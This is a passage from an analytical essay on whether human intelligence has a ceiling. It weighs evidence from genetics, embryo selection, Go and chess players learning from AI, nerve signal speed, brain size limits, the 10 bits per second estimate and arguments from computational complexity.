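Hsu's estimate also assumes that the effects keep adding up, however many favourable variants a person already has. Scientists can test this only in people who exist, all of whom are much closer to the average than the hypothetical person in his estimate. Height shows why the assumption may fail at such extremes. Like intelligence, height depends on thousands of small genetic effects, and its standard deviation among men is about 7 centimetres. A man 100 standard deviations above average would be almost nine metres tall, and his skeleton couldn't support him.

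*Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) ridicules the idea of turning every gene up to its maximum like a knob, and objects that nobody knows what an IQ of 1,000 means. Hsu had already conceded the point about IQ. The objection about genes is more serious, because a variant that helps an ordinary brain might do nothing, or cause harm, in a brain that already has thousands of other such variants. But even if Hsu's estimate is ten times too high, the corrected figure of ten standard deviations would still be far above the record of 6.7.

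Embryo selection would have a much smaller effect. Doctors would create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, test their DNA and implant the one with the highest predicted intelligence. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) announced an analysis of this method by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. In their simulation of 10 million couples, choosing the best of ten embryos raised IQ by an average of 11.5 points compared with choosing at random. They assumed that the genetic potential of one couple's embryos has a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 11.5 points.

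That figure requires a perfect genetic predictor. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculates that the variants measured by standard methods explain about a third of the variation in current test scores, which limits the gain from ten embryos to about nine points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the gain at about six points, even with the best predictor that studies of this kind could produce, and concludes that screening has limited use.

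All three figures are less than one standard deviation, so selecting once among ten embryos would be very unlikely to produce a new record. Repeated selection could reach an IQ of 201, the estimated record for everyone who has ever lived, in about nine generations from an average start, if every generation gained the full 11.5 points and both parents always came from selected families. "The best that existing genes could produce" could mean someone close to today's record or someone dozens of standard deviations above it, depending on whether people have to be born in the usual way.

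### People who learned from superhuman programs

There is better evidence about training, because some of the world's best players have improved by studying machines that beat them. After losing 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017, the Go champion Ke Jie said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. He was talking about the limits of the game, but human players also turned out to have room to improve.

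Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, KataGo, a superhuman Go program, chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The human move's score was 100 minus the difference between the two estimates in percentage points. Scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and similar programs became available.

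The score of an ordinary move rose by about 0.6 points. The score of a novel move, meaning the first in a game to depart from every earlier game on record, rose by about 1.1. Novel moves had been 0.6 points worse than other moves before the programs arrived and were only 0.1 points worse afterwards.

These gains are larger than they look, because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. If the gains simply add up, improving by 0.6 percentage points per move would raise a professional's chance of winning by about 18 percentage points over those moves, against an opponent who had not improved.

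Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had only memorised the programs' favourite moves. They removed the 40% or so of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the rest showed a similar improvement. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, where memorising the right reply would have been practically impossible because 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before by move 21.

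Besides the timing, a natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters* suggests that the programs caused the improvement. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new software and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. In another study the review describes, the quality of play rose by about two percentage points and levelled off in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. The plateau could be a human limit, or just the limit of what these players could learn in this way.

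The programs had less effect on which openings people chose. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 human games played between 1600 and 2024 and found only a modest, short-lived disruption. Play could still have improved, because players can start with familiar moves and handle the resulting positions more skilfully. But people remain far behind the programs. Beheim notes that no human has been rated above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. If those ratings are comparable, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

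In chess, researchers have tested whether people can learn ideas that only a machine had found. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's internal representations for concepts behind its plans. They kept those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that matched AlphaZero's games better than human games. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

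In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king enough for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen a few moves later.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
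| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but this is weaker evidence than the Go study because the sample is tiny and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general, although players at this level already do so routinely.

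Board games are also a rare example of machine discoveries changing how people solve problems, according to *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*. In medicine or politics, unlike in board games, a learner may wait years to find out whether a new idea works.

Still, both studies suggest that the best players before these programs existed had not reached the human limit. Part of a machine's lead over people can therefore be things people are able to learn, and a threshold based on ideal training would not count that part. But if ideal training includes learning from machines, the threshold will rise as machines improve, unless it already allows for what people could learn from future machines.

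Other parts of a machine's advantage are much harder to teach. Schut and colleagues distinguish superhuman knowledge and reasoning from sheer computing power. AlphaZero examines tens of thousands of positions a second, and a grandmaster could not learn to do the same, at least partly because nerve cells signal so slowly.

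## The argument from the speed of nerve signals

The most common physical reason for thinking that human intelligence has a ceiling is that nerve signals are slow. Past records and genetic models don't reveal where the human limit is, but every possible human would think with nerve cells, and physiologists know a good deal about how fast those work. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A nerve cell takes several milliseconds to pass a signal to the next cell, and signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than about 120 metres per second (m/s).
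2. A brain can therefore carry out only about 100 serial steps a second, since each has to wait for the one before.
3. Distant parts of a brain can work closely together only if signals cross it quickly, so a brain can't grow beyond a certain size without becoming slower.
4. These limits on speed and size put a ceiling on the mental ability of any possible human.
5. Electronic parts switch and communicate millions of times faster, and machines can be much larger than brains.
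6. Machines can therefore pass the human ceiling.

Most of these are claims about biology and physics that experiments can check. Step 4 instead assumes that a mind with limited speed must also have limited intelligence.

### The versions of Bostrom, Legg, and Yudkowsky and Soares

Most of the steps in this argument come from Bostrom's 2014 book. He put the peak firing rate of a neuron (a nerve cell) at about 200 times a second (200 Hz), compared with 2 billion cycles a second for a 2 GHz processor. He wrote that anything the brain does in under a second can't involve many more than a hundred operations in sequence. He gave 120 m/s as the top speed of a nerve signal and calculated how large a brain could be before signals took too long to travel between its parts. He presented these points as advantages of digital hardware over brains, and did not say that they set a maximum for human intelligence.

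In the Google DeepMind podcast of December 2025, the host, Hannah Fry, asked Shane Legg whether AI could produce science beyond anything humans have managed. He thought it would, and argued for this by comparing a brain with a data centre.

| | Brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | A few pounds | Several million pounds | About 1 million |
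| Signal frequency | 100–200 Hz | 10 billion Hz | 50–100 million |
| Signal speed | 30 m/s | 300,000 km/s | 10 million |

Legg concluded that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit of what is possible, just as people can't outrun a dragster or lift more than a crane. Like Carlsmith's list of constraints on the brain, this is a point about minds in general and doesn't show where the human ceiling is. The power ratio is also less impressive than it looks, because it measures how much energy a machine can use, not how much thinking it gets from each watt. A brain runs a whole human mind on 20 watts, while a single top-end AI chip can draw 1,000.

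Yudkowsky and Soares use firing rates alone. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another online supplement to their book, says that transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if it took 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person.

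The three versions differ slightly on neurons, and all are simplified. Some neurons can fire several hundred times a second, but the average neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, fires only a few times a second, partly because each spike uses energy. Firing rate is also an imperfect measure of how fast the brain can take serial steps, because each step requires one neuron to wait for another, whereas a neuron that fires 200 times a second is repeating its own signal.

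### How a nerve signal travels

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. When signals from other neurons raise this voltage past a threshold, channels in the cell's membrane open, positively charged sodium ions rush in, and the inside briefly becomes positive. Potassium ions then flow out and reset the membrane within a few milliseconds. Meanwhile, the change in voltage opens channels in the next patch of membrane, where the process repeats, so a pulse travels along the axon, the long fibre that carries the neuron's output.

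Each point along a nerve fibre, or axon, regenerates the pulse, much as each part of a burning fuse lights the next, although a fuse burns only once. The pulse therefore arrives at full strength over any distance, but each regeneration takes time. A copper wire has no such steps, and a signal in it travels at more than half the speed of light. At the end of the axon, the pulse usually releases chemicals that cross a tiny gap, the synapse, to the next neuron. The crossing takes up to about a millisecond, and the receiving neuron may need several more to add up its inputs and fire.

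A thicker fibre conducts faster because current spreads further ahead inside it. In a bare fibre, speed rises only with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed takes a fibre four times as thick. The signal for a squid's escape jet travels at roughly 25 m/s along an axon about half a millimetre thick. To reach 120 m/s in the same way, the axon would have to be more than a centimetre thick.

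Vertebrates have a better solution, a fatty insulation called myelin. It covers the fibre except at small gaps up to about a millimetre apart, and the pulse has to regenerate only at those gaps. In myelinated fibres, speed rises in direct proportion to diameter, by about 6 m/s for each micrometre (thousandth of a millimetre). A fibre that conducts at 120 m/s is therefore about 20 micrometres thick.

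Even with myelin, doubling a fibre's speed requires doubling its diameter, which quadruples its cross-section. One 20-micrometre fibre takes up as much room as 400 fibres of 1 micrometre. The nerves of the limbs have room for a few thick, fast fibres, which help a person react to a stumble. But most of the fibres that join the two halves of the brain are about a micrometre thick or less, so they conduct at around 6 m/s or slower. Bostrom's 120 m/s is a true upper limit for human nerves, but hardly any of the fibres people think with are that fast.

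### How large a brain can be

Suppose any two parts of a brain must be able to exchange signals, there and back, within 10 milliseconds. If signals travel at speed *v* and the round trip may take time *t*, the greatest possible width is

*L* = *v* × *t* / 2

At 120 m/s, this gives 120 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.6 metres. The result depends heavily on which nerve fibres the brain uses.

| Signal speed | Where it occurs | Greatest width | Volume of a sphere that wide |
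|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | Thin fibres without myelin | 5 mm | 0.07 cubic centimetres |
| 6 m/s | Myelinated fibres 1 micrometre thick | 3 cm | 14 cubic centimetres |
| 30 m/s | Legg's figure | 15 cm | 1.8 litres |
| 120 m/s | The fastest human fibres | 60 cm | 113 litres |
| 300,000 km/s | Light | 1,500 km | Larger than some dwarf planets |

A human brain has a volume of about 1.35 litres. Legg's figure puts this close to the size limit already, while Bostrom's would allow a brain more than 80 times as large. If the limit is calculated from the signal speed of an ordinary fibre inside the brain, the human brain exceeds it several times over.

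That last result suggests 10 milliseconds is too strict a limit. The neuroscientist James Ringo and colleagues calculated in 1994 that a signal takes more than 25 milliseconds to cross between the hemispheres through an average fibre, and twice that for a round trip. People can evidently think with such delays. Ringo and colleagues proposed that the brain copes by doing fast work within one hemisphere, which might be why the two sides specialise. A larger brain could divide its work further, and it would lose close coordination gradually, with no particular delay at which it stopped being one mind.

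The same formula applies to machines. One cycle of a 2 GHz processor lasts half a nanosecond, so a computer whose parts had to exchange signals within one cycle could be only 7.5 centimetres wide, about half the width of a brain. In a data centre 300 metres wide, a round trip takes at least 2 microseconds, or 4,000 cycles. That is still 5,000 times quicker than 10 milliseconds. But Legg's ratios for size and frequency can't simply be multiplied, because a machine that uses its full size for one train of thought can't run it at full clock speed.

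### Biological estimates of the limit

In *Biological Limits to Information Processing in the Human Brain* (1998), Peter Cochrane and two colleagues at the British telecoms company BT modelled how much a human-type brain could process per unit of time as its connections and conduction speed varied. A larger brain has more neurons, but its signals have further to go, and beyond some size the delays outweigh the gain. Cochrane's team estimated that the human brain performs about 20–30% below the best achievable level, which a brain of roughly twice the present volume would reach.

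If that is right, the best possible human brain is only modestly better at processing information than an ordinary one. But the model measures raw processing, and people with brains of similar size can differ enormously in what they achieve.

The neuroscientist Michel Hofman reached a somewhat higher limit on size. His review *Evolution of the human brain* gives the human brain about 100 billion neurons and more than 100,000 kilometres of connections. An intelligent system has to combine a lot of sensory information and compare it with as many memories as possible, as quickly as possible, so a brain's capacity depends on its architecture and on how long it takes to process signals. Hofman's models put the maximum useful volume at about 3.5 litres, between two and three times the present human volume. He argued that growth beyond that would make a brain less efficient.

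As mammal brains get larger, their wiring grows faster than the neurons it connects. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski (2000) compared 59 species of mammal and found that the volume of white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, rises as about the 1.23 power of the volume of grey matter, which contains the cell bodies. A brain with ten times as much grey matter therefore has about 17 times as much white matter.

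Suppose a brain doubles in every dimension, so that its volume rises eightfold, but its signal delays stay the same. Each long fibre is now twice as long, so it must conduct twice as fast, which requires it to be twice as thick. It then fills eight times its old volume. The white matter has also grown eightfold, so it has room for the same number of fibres as before, and any added neurons would have no fast long-distance connections.

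Samuel Wang and colleagues (2008) measured nerve fibres in mammals from shrews to whales and found that signals in the fastest fibres cross the cortex in 1–5 milliseconds, whatever the size of the brain. Large brains achieve this with a small number of very thick fibres, while most of the others are thin and slow.

Hofman's limit of 3.5 litres applies only to brains wired like a human one, since a sperm whale's brain is more than twice that size. Human brains are well below the limit, probably because of childbirth and the energy a brain uses. So of the four kinds of possible human, these models are most informative about people with existing genes, and the limit could move if someone redesigned the wiring.

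### A lifetime of thought in 75 seconds

The estimate of 100 serial steps a second assumes that each step takes about 10 milliseconds, including the time to gather inputs, fire and cross a synapse. In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that people recognise things and respond to them within a few hundred milliseconds, so the brain must do such tasks in fewer than about 100 steps. Simon Thorpe and colleagues (1996) tested this by flashing photographs on a screen for 20 milliseconds each. Volunteers had to say whether each photograph contained an animal, and their brain activity differed between pictures with and without animals after 150 milliseconds, or about 15 steps.

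Someone awake 16 hours a day for 70 years has about 1.5 billion waking seconds. At 100 serial steps a second, that makes 150 billion steps. A 2 GHz processor runs 150 billion clock cycles in 75 seconds.

However, a clock cycle does much less than a neural step. A processor core performs a few operations on a few numbers in one cycle, while billions of neurons and up to about 100 trillion synapses can act at the same time in one neural step. A single core that updated one synapse per cycle would take 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours, to complete one neural step, and around 240 million years to complete the whole life. These times are slightly too long, because most neurons are silent during any given 10 milliseconds.

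The two answers differ because the 75 seconds includes only the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another, with unlimited hardware to do the rest in parallel, while the 240 million years is for a machine that can do nothing in parallel. If the machine had plenty of hardware but needed 1,000 operations in sequence for each neural step, as Yudkowsky and Soares allow, the life would take about 21 hours.

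They consider that allowance very generous, and they don't claim that a thousand transistors could fully simulate a neuron. They say nobody knows how many transistors it takes to model a neuron's decision to fire, but they would be surprised if the longest chain of switches in that decision had to be much longer than a thousand. This answers the common objection that synapses are more complicated than transistors. Extra complexity requires more hardware, but it requires more time only if the extra work has to happen in sequence.

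A more serious problem for the comparison is that computers spend much of their time moving data. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a large language model has to fetch huge numbers of stored values from memory and pass them through dozens of layers in order. It usually produces tens or hundreds of tokens a second, on chips that run at billions of cycles a second. A person reads about four words a second. Current AI therefore handles text tens of times faster than people do, and most of the hardware's millionfold speed advantage is still unused. Engineers can use more of that advantage by improving chips and software, but they can't replace a person's axons with faster ones.

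### Do people with faster nerves score higher on IQ tests?

If slow signals hold intelligence back, people with faster nerves should be more intelligent on average. T. Edward Reed and Arthur Jensen (1992) tested this in *Conduction Velocity in a Brain Nerve Pathway of Normal Adults Correlates with Intelligence Level*. They showed a changing pattern to 147 male students and used electrodes on the scalp to time the response in the visual cortex, at the back of the head. They estimated signal speed by dividing the length of each student's head by the delay. The correlation between this speed and scores on a reasoning test was 0.26, or 0.37 after they corrected for the narrow range of ability among students.

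With a correlation of 0.26, speed accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. A student whose signals were one standard deviation faster than average would score about four IQ points higher.

It isn't clear that the study measured conduction speed. The response takes about a tenth of a second, and a head is about 19 centimetres long, so the calculated speeds are around 2 m/s. Fibres in the visual pathway conduct much faster, so most of the delay must come from processing in the eye and at synapses, where faster axons would not help. Using head length is also a problem because, if two students have the same delay, the one with the longer head gets the higher "speed", and brain size has its own modest correlation with IQ.

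Nerves in the arm give a cleaner measurement, because researchers can stimulate the nerve at one point and time the signal at another. The results are inconsistent. Philip Vernon and Monica Mori (1992) reported correlations of more than 0.4 between nerve signal speed and IQ, but Reed and Jensen had found none the year before, and a later study from Vernon's own laboratory failed to repeat the result. Frühling Rijsdijk and Dorret Boomsma (1997) found a correlation of about 0.15 in Dutch 18-year-old twins, though the same twins had shown none at 16.

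In 2004, Reed, Vernon and a colleague repeated the brain measurement with nearly 400 students of both sexes and reported that it confirmed the 1992 result. Lars Penke and colleagues (2012) also found a modest link when they scanned the brains of 420 people in their early seventies. The condition of their white matter accounted for about 10% of the differences in general intelligence, apparently because it affected how quickly they processed information. At that age, though, the link may partly reflect how well their brains have aged.

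Overall, faster signalling probably helps a little. But these studies compare people whose nerves all work at similar speeds, so they can't show how intelligent someone with nerves ten times as fast would be.

### Ten bits a second

Another way to estimate the speed of thought is to measure what people do instead of how fast their nerves carry signals. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

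Their main example is typing. A very good typist manages 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The force of each keystroke doesn't count because it doesn't affect the text. Typists rely on this predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Most people type more slowly. According to The New York Times (2024), a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers found an average of 51 words a minute, which is about 4 bits a second.

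People process information slowly even when finger speed isn't the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. A recent record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in roughly 12 bits a second before making any turns. Other tasks give broadly similar rates.

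| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | About 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top rank | About 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | About 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

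The highest of these figures is ten times the lowest, so "10 bits" is only a rough estimate. Zheng and Meister say that the figure for speech is too high because it includes much of the redundancy of language. These differences are small compared with the gap they want to explain. The light-sensitive cells in one eye can take in over a billion bits a second, about 100 million times as much as a person acts on.

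"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" calculates that a person who took in 10 bits a second without sleep for 100 years would learn less than 4 gigabytes. Meta trained its 2024 language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. At four characters per token and one bit per character, that is around 7,500 gigabytes, or almost 2,000 times as much. If the 10-bit estimate is right, no human, however good their memory, could read as much in a lifetime as an AI model already has.

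### Replies to the estimate

Zheng and Meister anticipated several objections. They reply to the claim that some people have photographic memories by arguing that such people would win every memory contest, yet the champions stay near 10 bits a second. They also note that vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, and that people feel they see a whole scene in sharp detail because they can look at any part of it when they want to.

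Critics have focused on what the estimate leaves out. In 2025, the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Sauerbrei, who accepted the low figure for conscious tasks, had already told The New York Times that including the unconscious signals that control the body would give a vastly higher rate. Meister largely agrees about the scope, and says in Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that the tasks surveyed mostly involve conscious processing.

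Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has a stake in the question, estimates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second. It assumes that 14 groups of joints can each be in one of ten positions, recorded ten times a second. This overestimates the information because it treats every position as equally likely each time. Joints move smoothly and together, so the next posture is largely predictable. A fair figure would be lower, though it could still be well above 10 bits a second.

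*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains both figures by treating the 10 bits as the rate at which a person forms and selects distinctions that change the outcome of a task. The body and lower levels of control handle much of the remaining complexity. The lower rate is probably the relevant one for superintelligence, since few definitions require a system to keep its balance. It is still a poor measure of the quality of thought, because choosing among 30 legal chess moves yields at most about 5 bits whether the player is a beginner or Magnus Carlsen.

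The estimate supports the view that human thought is slow, but it doesn't show that slow nerve signals are the cause. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, the same as the estimate for a whole person, and the optic nerve can carry up to 100 million. At 100 steps a second, a person has about ten neural steps for each bit of behaviour. The delay on each signal therefore helps explain why one train of thought is slow, but not why people have only one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be much smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and called their inability to do so a deep mystery.

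A shortage of neurons doesn't seem to explain why people think about only one thing at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that a realistic model of a decision-making circuit needs just 2,000 neurons, and that the prefrontal cortex, the region most involved in planning, has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies. One explanation they discuss is that brains evolved to steer animals around, and an animal can go only one way at a time. Nobody has identified a part of the brain that imposes this limit on thought.

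The human ceiling depends on why people can follow only one line of thought at a time. If the cause is an evolutionary accident, some possible human might follow several at once with nerves no faster than anyone else's. But the neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a built-in speed limit that neural engineering may never overcome. A brain implant wouldn't help if the limit is in thinking itself. Zheng and Meister predict that Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink aims to connect brains to computers at high speed, would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would work just as well.

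### What slow signals rule out

The argument gives two bounds. If signals travel at speed *v* and must be able to make a round trip between any two parts of a brain within time *t*, the brain can be at most *vt*/2 wide. If each serial step takes at least 10 milliseconds, a person can complete at most 100 steps per second, however many neurons work in parallel. Neither bound limits how much a brain can achieve in each step, or what a person could work out with unlimited time.

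The bound on steps puts some tasks with deadlines beyond every possible human. In 1999, the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that requires squaring a number about 80 trillion times. After each squaring, the solver divides the result by a fixed 616-digit number and squares the remainder. Nobody knows a shortcut that doesn't use the fixed number's secret factors. Even someone who could do each squaring in a single neural step would need about 25,000 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved the puzzle in 2019 by running an ordinary computer for about three and a half years, so the bound applies only to people who have to work in their heads.

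## Objections to a ceiling on human intelligence

Someone who lived long enough could solve Rivest's puzzle with a pencil, so only lack of time puts it beyond people. If the same is true of every mental task, human intelligence has no ceiling. Critics also argue that fast thinking isn't the same as good thinking, that "human" has no clear boundary, and that nobody could ever observe the best possible human.

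### Unlimited time

When Alan Turing defined computation in 1936, he modelled his machine on a clerk who reads one symbol at a time, follows fixed rules and writes on paper. A universal Turing machine can run any program, and a patient enough clerk can do the same. In *Genius dogs*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) wrote that anyone of normal intelligence could act as a universal Turing machine with enough scrap paper. So if a superintelligence is a computer program, a person could work through it by hand and get the same answers.

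The physicist David Deutsch goes further, calling people "universal explainers" who can understand anything that can be explained. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality are beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answered him in *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage that *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces. He argues that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If people lack something that no computer can supply, part of the world is inexplicable, and he considers believing that little better than believing in the supernatural.

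Turing's result is about computing, but Deutsch's claim is about understanding, and a clerk can work through a translation program by hand without learning a word of Mandarin. Deutsch's two options also don't quite cover the possibility that an explanation makes sense to a mind that can hold a million details at once but is too large for any unaided person to grasp, however long they spend on it. Such an explanation would not be supernatural. Deutsch's remedy would be to add hardware to the person's brain, but then it is unclear whether the person still counts as an ordinary human.

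Even for plain computing, assuming unlimited time obscures how long the work would take. A language model with 10 billion parameters (the stored numbers that determine its behaviour) performs about 20 billion arithmetic operations for each token. A clerk who did one operation every ten seconds, without sleep, would need about 6,300 years to produce one token and more than 120,000 years to produce a short sentence.

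In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) argues that some gaps are so large that they amount to differences in kind, such as the gap between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Complexity theory, his field, studies how the number of steps a problem needs grows with its size, *n*. If *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 steps, which a person working at 100 steps a second would finish in 100 seconds. At the same speed, a method that takes 2^*n* steps would need about 400 billion billion years.

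Aaronson also shows that calling something "possible in principle" rules out very little. Any conversation between two people has a finite length, so a finite table could list every conversation they might have had up to a given point, with a sensible next reply beside each one. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but a machine that looked up its replies in it would count as a computer that can converse. By the same standard, a dull but patient clerk can do everything Einstein did. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that two computers that can both run any program in theory may differ hugely in practice, because real computers have limited memory and speed.

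Hassabis and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued about this publicly in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis wrote that brains are approximate Turing machines, which can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun thinks human generality is an illusion, and says people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to explore enough sequences of moves. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote, argues in response to Hassabis that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their time, memory and attention are limited.

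Deutsch accepts part of this. In *David Deutsch*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people could not solve many travelling-salesman problems (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) within the age of the universe. He regards this as a limit on speed rather than on the kinds of thing people can work out.

The objection therefore defeats every human ceiling except those with a deadline. The choice of deadline still matters a great deal. A working lifetime is a natural limit for one person, but scientists routinely finish what earlier generations began, so successive researchers who leave good notes have a much higher ceiling together than any of them has alone.

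### Better methods

A deadline limits the number of steps a person can take, but a better method may need far fewer of them. Suppose someone has to find the largest whole number that divides both 1,114,036 and 1,037,036 exactly. The obvious approach is to try every number up to the smaller one, which takes just over a million divisions. A better method, which Euclid described in about 300 BC, is to divide the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until nothing is left over.

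| Division | Remainder |
|---|---|
| 1,114,036 ÷ 1,037,036 | 77,000 |
| 1,037,036 ÷ 77,000 | 36,036 |
| 77,000 ÷ 36,036 | 4,928 |
| 36,036 ÷ 4,928 | 1,540 |
| 4,928 ÷ 1,540 | 308 |
| 1,540 ÷ 308 | 0 |

The answer is 308, the last divisor. The method works because any number that divides both original numbers also divides the remainder, so each step makes the numbers smaller without changing the answer.

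At 30 seconds per division, Euclid's method takes three minutes, while the obvious method takes almost a year of nonstop work. Someone who thought 10,000 times faster but knew only the obvious method would need about 52 minutes, still far longer than an ordinary person using Euclid's method.

A better method can overcome any fixed advantage in speed if the problem is large enough. Aaronson gives the example of multiplying two *n*-digit numbers, which takes about *n*² steps by the method children learn and about *n* log *n* log log *n* by more advanced ones. For million-digit numbers, the advanced methods need roughly 12,000 times fewer steps, ignoring constant factors. Around 1960, the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov suspected that no method could do much better than *n*². Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student whose brain ran no faster than other people's, disproved this within about a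 week.

Memory can also replace steps. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) describes a child who multiplies 771 by 81 quickly because she knows the products of single digits by heart. If she had memorised every product of a three-digit and a two-digit number, she could recall the answer. There are 81,000 such products, which a determined person might conceivably learn. A table for pairs of ten-digit numbers would need tens of billions of billions of entries, so memory soon stops being a substitute for calculation as the numbers get longer.

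Some skilled judgements need few serial steps. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to choose chess moves without looking ahead. Each choice took a few dozen serial steps, fewer than a brain can take in a second, yet the network reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast online games against people. It relied on extensive parallel processing and on what it had learned from millions of games. A brain can also process information in parallel and draw on what it has learned.

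Defenders of the ceiling can reply that machines can use good methods too. If a person and a computer both know Euclid's method, the computer is faster. Genewein and colleagues note that extra computing power alone achieves little in almost any realistic problem, including chess, unless the search becomes more efficient. But for some tasks, such as Rivest's puzzle, nobody knows a shortcut.

A serious objection remains to the fourth step of the argument from nerve signals, which infers limited ability from limited speed. To set a ceiling on ability, someone would have to know the best method any human could use for each task. Nobody knows that even for most problems in mathematics, where methods are easiest to study.

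### Where "human" ends

Deutsch argues that people can overcome limits of speed and memory by upgrading themselves. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he told Patel, people can use the same technology to think just as fast. If upgraded people count as possible humans, every advance in hardware also raises the human ceiling.

The 1998 *FAQ* lists a human brain "augmented with extra circuitry" as one form that a superintelligence could take. If a superintelligence must also surpass the best possible human, this produces a contradiction, because the same augmented person could set the human ceiling and also have to exceed it.

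Deutsch also guesses that surgeons could in principle transfer a human mind's program into an ape's brain by intricately changing its neurons. If every modification is allowed, the best possible ape is as intelligent as the best possible human, so the word "human" no longer sets a limit on intelligence.

There is no obvious point at which an enhanced person stops being human. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with faster artificial ones. No single replacement seems enough to turn a human into something else, but after about 100 billion replacements none of the original neurons are left. This is a version of the ancient paradox of the heap, the puzzle of how many grains one can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap.

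Many useful words, such as "tall" and "bald", have vague boundaries. Computer scientists also rely on a rough boundary. They call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, and inefficient if it grows exponentially. Aaronson admits that this can give silly results. A method that takes *n*^10,000 steps counts as efficient but is too slow to use, while one that takes 1.00000001^*n* steps counts as inefficient but would run quickly on most problems. He defends the distinction because such cases rarely come up.

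That defence doesn't help with the best possible human, because a maximum is far more sensitive to a boundary than an average is. The line between hills and mountains, for example, hardly affects the average height of hills, but it determines the height of the tallest possible hill. Similarly, if each enhancement makes people more intelligent, the best possible human is whoever has the most enhancement that the definition of "human" permits, so the threshold is always set by a borderline case.

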